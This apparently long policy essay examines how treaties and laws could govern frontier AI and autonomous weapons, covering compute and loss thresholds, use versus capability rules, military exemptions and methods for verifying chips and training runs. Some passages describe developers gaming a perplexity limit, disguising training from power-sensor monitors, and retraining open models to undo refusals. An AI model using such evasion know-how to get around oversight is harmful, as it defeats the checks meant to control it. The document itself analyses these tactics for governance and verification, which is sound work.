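| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Mowshowitz also noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart.

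Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a limit by making the number worse while barely reducing the model's abilities, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网 reports.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the first tactic. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was an attempt to cheat or a real improvement.

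Even honest developers would need a common way to measure loss. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing unadjusted loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. They are probably right, since developers could measure loss per character instead, but the rule has to include the adjustment.

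Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party applies it. They expect it to slow development somewhat and think developers could improve the standard over time. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This would be harder to game than a single number but would leave the auditors with more to judge.

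### Numbers as legal proxies

Lawmakers often regulate something they can measure in place of the thing they care about. A minimum voting age, for example, is a crude proxy for maturity, but nobody can change their age to get around it. A compute threshold is easier to get around because developers can change how they use compute, and they have commercial reasons to get more from each operation even without regulation.

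Arms control faced this problem after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons as a proxy for fighting power. German engineers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, and built "pocket battleships" with far heavier guns than cruisers of similar size carried. The ships also secretly exceeded the limit. Inspectors could have caught that, but the better engineering would still have weakened the rule.

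Defining frontier AI by a compute threshold would spare diplomats some of the arguments that occupied the GGE, because they can estimate training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens without agreeing on what "identify" means. They would still have to agree on which operations to count and, after every technical advance, on whether the threshold still covered the models that worried them.

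The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and separately lists the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Novichok nerve agents were therefore illegal as weapons before members added them to the lists in 2019. If a member objects to a change in the lists, a conference of all members can still approve it by a two-thirds majority. An agreement on frontier AI could similarly describe the danger in words and use compute or perplexity only to decide which models to examine more closely. The EU takes a similar approach, presuming that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk while keeping the power to designate others.

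The revision procedure would matter more for AI than for chemicals, because a compute threshold has to come down as algorithms improve. Each reduction would cover models that had been exempt, and the countries whose companies built them would have the most reason to object. If revisions required consensus, one of those countries could make the treaty obsolete by blocking any reduction.

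## Rules on uses and rules on capabilities

An agreement needs a definition of the systems it covers and rules for the people who own them. A use rule forbids an act, such as attacking people with a weapon that no human controls. A capability rule forbids making or possessing something, or allows it only on conditions such as a licence or a safety test. An owner who locks a system in a warehouse and never switches it on may have broken a capability rule but cannot have broken a use rule.

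### Where existing law falls

The law of armed conflict consists largely of use rules. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, cites two from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions: the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets and the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A soldier can break either rule with an ordinary rifle. Arms treaties and AI laws are more mixed:

| Rule | What it forbids or conditions | Kind |
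|--|--|--|
| CCW protocol on incendiary weapons | Air attacks with them on targets among civilians | Use |
| 1997 mine treaty | Making, holding, transferring or using anti-personnel mines | Capability and use |
| Two-tier approach, restrictions | Using autonomous weapons outside set targets, areas and times | Use |
| Two-tier approach, prohibitions | Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Capability, if the ban covers possession |
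| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Marketing or using AI for social scoring, among other things | Use and supply |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making or holding toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose | Capability, depending on purpose |
| EU duties above a compute threshold | Offering a model without assessing and reducing its risks | Capability |

It is hard to decide what the two-tier approach should prohibit, because autonomy is often only a setting on a weapon. A Phalanx crew can turn automatic mode on and off, so a ban on owning the gun would also ban its ordinary modes. Bruun notes that states have based past prohibitions on a weapon's physical description, functions, effects or uses, and considers functions the most relevant basis here. A treaty could then forbid functions that leave the user unable to control the choice of target. Such a treaty would regulate how people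 make a decision more than it would regulate a technology, which Bruun thinks may be new to arms control.

The AI Act's prohibitions often apply when a system is marketed. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Developers may still build systems that can generate images, but they may not market one that is intended for the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

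### The general purpose criterion

Diplomats who banned chemical weapons had to deal with substances that factories need. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The diplomats could not reasonably ban chlorine itself, but a ban only on chlorine attacks would let an army stockpile shells filled with it.

Under its general purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

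The criterion is why Novichok agents were illegal as weapons before the convention listed them. It also covers chlorine, which is still not listed. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on towns in 2017 and 2018, and Syria lost some of its rights as a member, as Wasil and colleagues note. But the convention could not have kept chlorine out of the country, because Syria needed it to treat water.

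An equivalent for frontier AI would forbid anyone to hold a model with a dangerous ability except for permitted purposes. The clause on types and quantities would be hard to apply. Forty tonnes of chlorine look ordinary at a waterworks and suspicious at an artillery depot, but a single copy of a model is enough for either a permitted or a prohibited purpose, and the file is the same. Inspectors would have to check who has access to the model, whether someone has removed its safeguards, and whether it is connected to a weapon. These facts are evidence of purpose, but an owner could change many of them in an afternoon.

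### The case for use rules

Supporters of use rules point out that frontier AI is dual-use. Banning a model would take it away from everyone, including honest users who would be unaffected by a ban on using it for attacks. Bruun and colleagues report that, in submissions for a 2025 UN report on military AI, many states asked for rules based on how people apply AI rather than on the technology itself.

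A use rule that many people break may still burden honest users. Developers under pressure to prevent misuse will monitor their customers and refuse ambiguous requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. A capability rule can preserve civilian benefits. Nuclear power stations, for example, run under international inspection. The important comparison is whether licensing a technology is a greater burden than policing everyone who uses it.

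Use rules also fit the law that courts and armies already apply. A commander who deliberately bombs a market commits a crime whether or not a computer suggested it. But existing law is vaguest about human control, which is what autonomous weapons change. By 2025 most delegations in Geneva had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues, without agreeing whether the law already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross thought it did, while the United States regarded such control as useful guidance on how to comply, not as an obligation. A rule that only repeats existing law would not settle that disagreement.

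### The case for capability rules

Punishing someone who released an engineered virus would not stop the epidemic. The risk of such irreversible harm is a strong argument for denying most people access to a few capabilities, but it does not extend to everything a frontier model can do. A bank can compensate a fraud victim, and a company can often restore files from a backup. Rules on uses can also prevent harm, since police can arrest people for preparing a crime.

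Copying is a more general problem. Developers store a trained model as a file of its parameters, or weights. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. A developer cannot recall a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded.

Copying weakens capability rules too. Once thousands of people have the file, a ban on holding it is about as hard to enforce as a ban on misusing it. Running the model also takes hardware, since the uncompressed weights alone would fill the memory of eleven 80-gigabyte chips. Copying is therefore a much stronger reason to control models before anyone publishes or steals them than to ban possession afterwards.

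Rules on capabilities also avoid the need to judge a state's intentions. A government that trains a model for medical research may also have acquired one it can use for weapons research, and its rivals cannot see which use it intends. Intent is harder to judge between states than it is for courts, which routinely infer it from conduct, or for a company that hosts a model on its own servers and can read customers' requests. A foreign government cannot read a military laboratory's logs, and even if it judges another state's intentions correctly, they may change under new leaders.

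### A general chatbot in the Iran war

The US used a general-purpose model in the targeting process for its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Olson (2026) observes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the model, Anthropic's Claude, can also draft a marketing email.

Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates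 that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is one every 86 seconds, although many officers were working at once and had probably prepared some of the targets before the war.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helped other parts of Maven work together and made the system easier to operate. According to the article, Claude did not itself recommend targets. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target.

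A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied on either account, because a person still had to act on the list before a missile was fired. A rule on capabilities would do little better, because the abilities involved were sorting, summarising and ranking information, which are much of what businesses buy chatbots for. The remaining option is a rule on how armies use such lists.

The rule would have to require more than a human decision. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to preliminary findings, US intelligence records still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military base. Klare says it is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Defense One argues that targeting had become too fast for people to check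 the data. If so, the military could have followed the policy that humans select targets and still hit the school. A stricter rule might require an officer to check each target against recent images, but the wording on human review was removed from the Geneva draft in September 2026.

Anthropic set its own use rules, refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon wanted to use the software "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected similar wording because US law permits some domestic surveillance, which a promise to stay within the law would not prevent.

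In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk to its supply chain under two statutes. Courts have split over the designations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

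By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and Klare names OpenAI as one of the replacements. A supplier's rules on use can delay a government and cost it money, but they cannot prevent the use if another supplier will accept the work.

### Hacking tools and open models

A model that can break into computer networks is useful to the people who protect them. Attackers and defenders both search for a flaw and test whether it gives them a way in. Their work differs only after that, when the defender repairs the flaw and the attacker exploits it.

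The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime handles this mainly through intent. Its members agree to criminalise unauthorised access to computers. They also agree to criminalise making or supplying programs designed primarily for such crimes, if the maker or supplier intends them to be used to commit one. The convention expressly exempts authorised security testing. This approach resembles the general purpose criterion, but a general model is not "designed primarily" for hacking, even if it becomes very good at it.

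Export controls show how a capability rule can hurt defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added technology for "intrusion software" to their control lists. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

Use rules are also hard to enforce here, because hackers often work from countries that will not arrest them. Conditions on access look more promising than banning the model or relying on criminal law. A developer could test a model's hacking ability before release, give defenders access first and check the identity of anyone who later wants the full ability. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes a step in this direction. According to Bruun and colleagues, it directs developers of the most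 advanced models to assess four risks by default: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed the code, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

Early access helps only if defenders repair their networks before another developer offers the same ability without conditions. Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender, because an intelligence agency may protect its own government's computers and also break into those of another.

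Conditions on access disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without opening an account or leaving a record. With a modest amount of further training, users can also undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A rule on use still binds these users, but the police may not learn who they are, even after they cause harm.

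The EU's 2026 amendment shows how little a law can require of a developer at that stage. A company that offers its system through a website can follow up reports of misuse. For open releases, the preamble calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", so the developer may not have had to prevent misuse by a user who retrains the model.

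Governments' last good opportunity to control an open model is before its weights are published. They could require developers to test for a few extreme dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and to withhold the weights of a model that fails. This would burden universities, small companies and countries without a frontier developer, which rely on open models to study and adapt the technology. A single country outside the agreement could also undermine the restriction by publishing an equally capable model. Rules on use are probably good enough for fraud or spam, where victims can often recover.

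### The military exemption

The two most prominent legal instruments on AI largely leave out the uses discussed in the Geneva talks. The EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption also covers private contractors. Among the reasons that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives for it are that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law governs military activity.

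The exemption depends on use. The Act does not cover a system sold to civilians when an army uses it for defence, according to the part of the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. A European army could therefore put a general chatbot into its targeting software without the Act applying to that use. The chatbot's developer would probably still have to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, because it also sells the model to civilians. A capability rule could thus cover a model that is later used in war, even though the Act's rules on uses would not apply there.

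The Act does not help a developer that objects to a military use. Constantin notes that a European company in Anthropic's position could rely only on its contract. The EU does, however, encourage military use. Its 2025 strategy for applying AI names defence as one of eleven priority sectors, which Bruun and colleagues call a departure from the EU's practice of keeping civilian and military AI separate.

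National security is also a broader category than war. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security. The legal blog Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. It also says that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

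The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty had 21 signatures by September 2026, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains three exclusions, and the European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) describes the same three in the final treaty:

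- National defence is wholly outside the treaty, because the organisation's statute excludes it.
- Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside the treaty, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

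Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption". The proviso that states must respect international law softens the exemption somewhat, but they already had to do so.

For frontier AI, the exclusion of research may matter just as much. The treaty would usually not apply if a company trained a model with dangerous abilities and kept it in-house for its own research. The treaty also does not ban any use. Under the draft, each party assesses for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

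Together, these exemptions cover AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and much of what intelligence agencies do. The AI Act's drafters could point to international law as governing the use of lethal force, but the talks meant to make that law more specific have produced no treaty. That leaves general humanitarian law, national policy and the terms suppliers write into their contracts.

Arms control treaties cannot exempt armies in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them keep toxic chemicals only for purposes such as protective research, or for military purposes that do not depend on the chemicals' toxicity. A frontier AI treaty with the EU's exemption could restrain companies and criminals, but it would not reassure a government worried about what a rival's army is building.

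## Verification and the role of computing power

A government that limits its own army or its AI companies will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. For autonomous weapons that evidence is hard to collect, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting the training of a frontier model, which usually takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Many proposals for AI treaties therefore start with counting chips.

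### Looking for autonomy

Around 40 countries own remotely operated armed drones. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the same drone could choose its own targets if its onboard computer ran different control software, with no change to its cameras, engine or bomb racks. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire themselves.

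Inspectors would therefore have to read the weapon's code. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) reports that people at the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject doubted that any country would allow this. Armies have good reason to refuse, since code that shows how a drone recognises a tank also shows how to disguise one. A state that wanted to cheat could also make its code hard to read. Even after an honest inspection, the army could soon upload a version that allows autonomous attack.

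A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and for attachment points under the wings. Altmann would have preferred one for that reason, but thinks countries will not give up such drones now that so many own them.

*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes less intrusive checks. Inspectors could look for AI chips inside a weapon and trace which parts they control. They could also compute a cryptographic hash of the software they had approved, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. By computing the hash again at the next visit, inspectors could tell whether the software had changed. But an army could load the approved version before each visit and remove it afterwards.

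Altmann and Gubrud proposed in 2013 to check attacks instead of weapons. Their scheme works as follows:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
2. Software computes a hash of each record and adds the time. The army keeps the records, and a treaty organisation collects only the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the original information.
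3. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks to see some of them. It picks attacks at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human.
4. The organisation computes the hashes again. If they match, the army has not altered the records since the attack.

Armed forces already record most remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be small. The scheme would catch an army that edited its records, but an army might instead leave an attack out of them. A video of an operator pressing a button also cannot show whether the operator had time to assess the target.

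Other evidence could fill some of these gaps. Kallenborn suggests examining the wreckage of drones, which Russia and Ukraine lose in enormous numbers. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated on its own, while the absence of an AI chip would suggest that a drone could not have done so. Encryption and self-destruct devices would make this work harder. All these methods reveal more about how an army has used its drones than about what its stored drones can do, so they suit a rule on use better than a ban on possession.

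### Treaties without inspectors

The difficulty of verifying a treaty does not by itself explain why the Geneva talks stalled. States adopted five protocols under the same convention, including the ban on blinding lasers, even though it has never had much verification. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* notes that the convention has no formal process for resolving concerns about compliance. The amended protocol on mines requires annual reports, but no inspectors check them.

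*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind.

Verification was not a prominent topic in the debate on autonomous weapons when Altmann wrote in 2024. In November 2026 the final dispute was over whether to negotiate at all, well before anyone had to agree on inspections. Verification might have become an obstacle later, because a secret stock of autonomous weapons could give an army a larger advantage than a secret stock of blinding lasers. Altmann warns that governments have sometimes claimed a treaty was unverifiable to avoid opposing it openly. Better verification methods would remove that excuse, but they would not make Russia or the United States want a treaty.

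### Why computing power looks easier to check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains why researchers have turned to compute for verification. Nobody can yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to prove to another government what the model will do. Computing hardware is more promising because frontier training needs a great deal of it, large sites are easy to see, governments can physically withhold chips, and engineers can count the operations. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

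The supply chain has other bottlenecks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip. The parts for a simple autonomous drone have no comparable bottleneck.

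A short calculation shows how many chips inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that in training. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, then takes

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

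The site would draw 32 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 such chips. A developer could use fewer chips, but the run would take about 290 days with 10,000 and almost eight years with 1,000.

If better algorithms halve the compute required, a developer can train an equally capable model with 16,000 chips instead of 32,000. A second halving brings the number to 8,000 and a third to 4,000. If the parties to a treaty lower its threshold to keep up, inspectors have to find smaller sites.

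The decline may be faster than one halving a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 32,000 chips would require about 1,200 three years later.

The threshold therefore largely determines how hard an agreement is to verify. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals with thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, all below California's.

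| Threshold | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Approximate power |
|--|--|--|
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^21 FLOP (lowest in the review) | 1, for 29 days | 1 kilowatt |

### Methods for checking compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and that the country has no large undeclared stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The readiness column below follows those ratings where they exist.

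| Method | What it detects | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|--|--|--|--|
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing | How much computing power a country has, and where | Near-term |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared sites | Little from satellites; power data show how busy a site is | Usable now for large sites |
| Site inspection | Undeclared or missing equipment at a known site | Layout, security and perhaps technical secrets | Usable now |
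| Sensors on the power supply | Training on chips declared for other work | Perhaps details of the model | Tests on single chips |
| Training records | False claims about a training run | Code, data and weights, unless the check protects them | Needs research |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Computation beyond what a licence allows | Little, unless the chip has a back door | Needs research |

A registry would begin at the factory, where an inspector would record each chip's serial number. Every later sale would need an entry, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were there. Between visits, a trusted server could send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so it is hard to make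 a smuggled chip appear to be near its registered location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related system for rented chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. The system would not cover developers that own their chips unless they also had to report.

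Finding unregistered chips is harder. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

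Electricity records can help confirm that a suspected site is a data centre, since data centres draw power steadily day and night while most offices do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar patterns. The records are also less useful for identifying smaller data centres, because a load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a mid-sized business.

### Watching what the chips do

An inspector at a declared data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would let an inspector tell them apart, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

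Recent experiments show that working chips give off a signal that can reveal what kind of work they are doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models in training and in use, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was particularly easy to recognise because the chip's power use changes when it updates the model's parameters.

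Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. They tested the software on each disguise after preparing it with the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

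Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work and had the software raise an alarm whenever the signal looked different. Because the software is not taught to recognise training, an inspector does not need to anticipate every way of disguising it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

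That is a very good result on one chip, but the method would be difficult to use at a large site. If each of 32,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 3,600 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips or check only a sample. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added training to that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without giving any sign that it was failing. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, whereas a frontier run involves thousands of chips working together.

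The sensors could expose a company's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights. A company would want to limit the precision of an inspector's measurements, while the inspector would want enough detail to detect disguised computation.

Inspectors could also record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes, and later use the recordings to check the operator's claims. However, the recording device is still a schematic design, and it could not help find an undeclared data centre.

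### Checking training records

A developer could prove more by keeping records of the training. Periodically during a run, it would save a snapshot of the model's weights, record which data came next and give inspectors a hash of both. Inspectors would later choose a few segments at random, repeat the training for each from its starting snapshot on the recorded data, and check whether they arrived at the next snapshot. They could also look for undeclared work by comparing the total computation in the declared runs with what the site's chips could have done.

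Inspectors would need computers that both sides trusted. Repeating a thousandth of a 10^26-operation training run would occupy 32 chips for 90 days, which is affordable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together, so that neither could copy the other's models. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to detect data or code designed to fool a partial rerun.

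### Building the check into the chip

Mechanisms inside chips could reduce the need for visits. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of security blocks each hold an allowance of computation, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops an essential circuit until the authorities issue a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most about half a percent of an H100's transistors.

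Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". These experts disagree partly about how well a chip can resist a government that can take it apart in its own laboratory. Ansari thinks a chip would only need to show clearly that someone had tampered with it, like the seals IAEA inspectors use, which cannot stop an intruder but show that someone has opened them.

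Governments may object even if the engineering works. A chip that stops working without a licence gives whoever issues the licence power over another country's economy. One proposal would require several governments to approve any shutdown, but China would still have to trust that an American chip had no hidden switch. A power meter that both sides have taken apart and inspected does not raise this concern.

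The methods in Ansari's survey that treaties most need tend to be the least mature. As a partial answer, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access can often substitute for technology. Governments could station inspectors permanently in data centres while engineers worked on something less intrusive. This would be quicker to set up, but rivals would have to accept more foreign visitors in some of their most sensitive buildings.

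Employees are another source of evidence. A large training run involves many of them, and some may object to a violation or accidentally reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence relatively ready to use, though nobody knows how effective they would be. Their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are, and a military project can choose its staff more carefully than a company can.

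### What nuclear inspectors learned

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and nuclear test bans have no known major failures, but that weaker systems did fail. The IAEA originally concentrated on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments gave the agency more power to investigate undeclared sites.

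An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it spent most of its effort perfecting checks at known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight sets of proposals for AI agreements paid more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

The nuclear record is more encouraging about secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so there is a precedent for asking states to disclose the addresses of data centres. They also began by inspecting medium-range missiles and later extended inspections to long-range ones, which mattered more to both sides. For AI, Baker recommended developing secure ways to inspect chips and setting up a limited system that governments could expand in an emergency. But Ansari's ratings suggest that much of the technical work still had to be done three years later.

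The number of sites to inspect could be manageable at first. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. If thresholds fell so far that inspectors had to cover every data centre above 0.1 megawatts, they would have between 10,000 and 30,000 to inspect.

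No number of inspections would remove all doubt about compliance. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Governments negotiating over AI would also have to decide how many alarms justify an inspection, and might likewise agree only on what they could check from a distance.

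Governments negotiating AI verification would also be starting at a bad time. By Wan and colleagues' count, governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the United States and Russia without a formal system for monitoring each other's nuclear arsenals. Negotiators can still use old treaties as models, but few diplomats have recently negotiated an inspection system with a rival.

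### A draft agreement against superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to combine these methods comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in California that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. Their draft would:

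- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a monitored facility
- restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The limit on chips complements the thresholds. At the speeds assumed above, 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would find it very hard to break the ban without pooling its chips with someone else's. The ban would also have covered models that are no longer especially large, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

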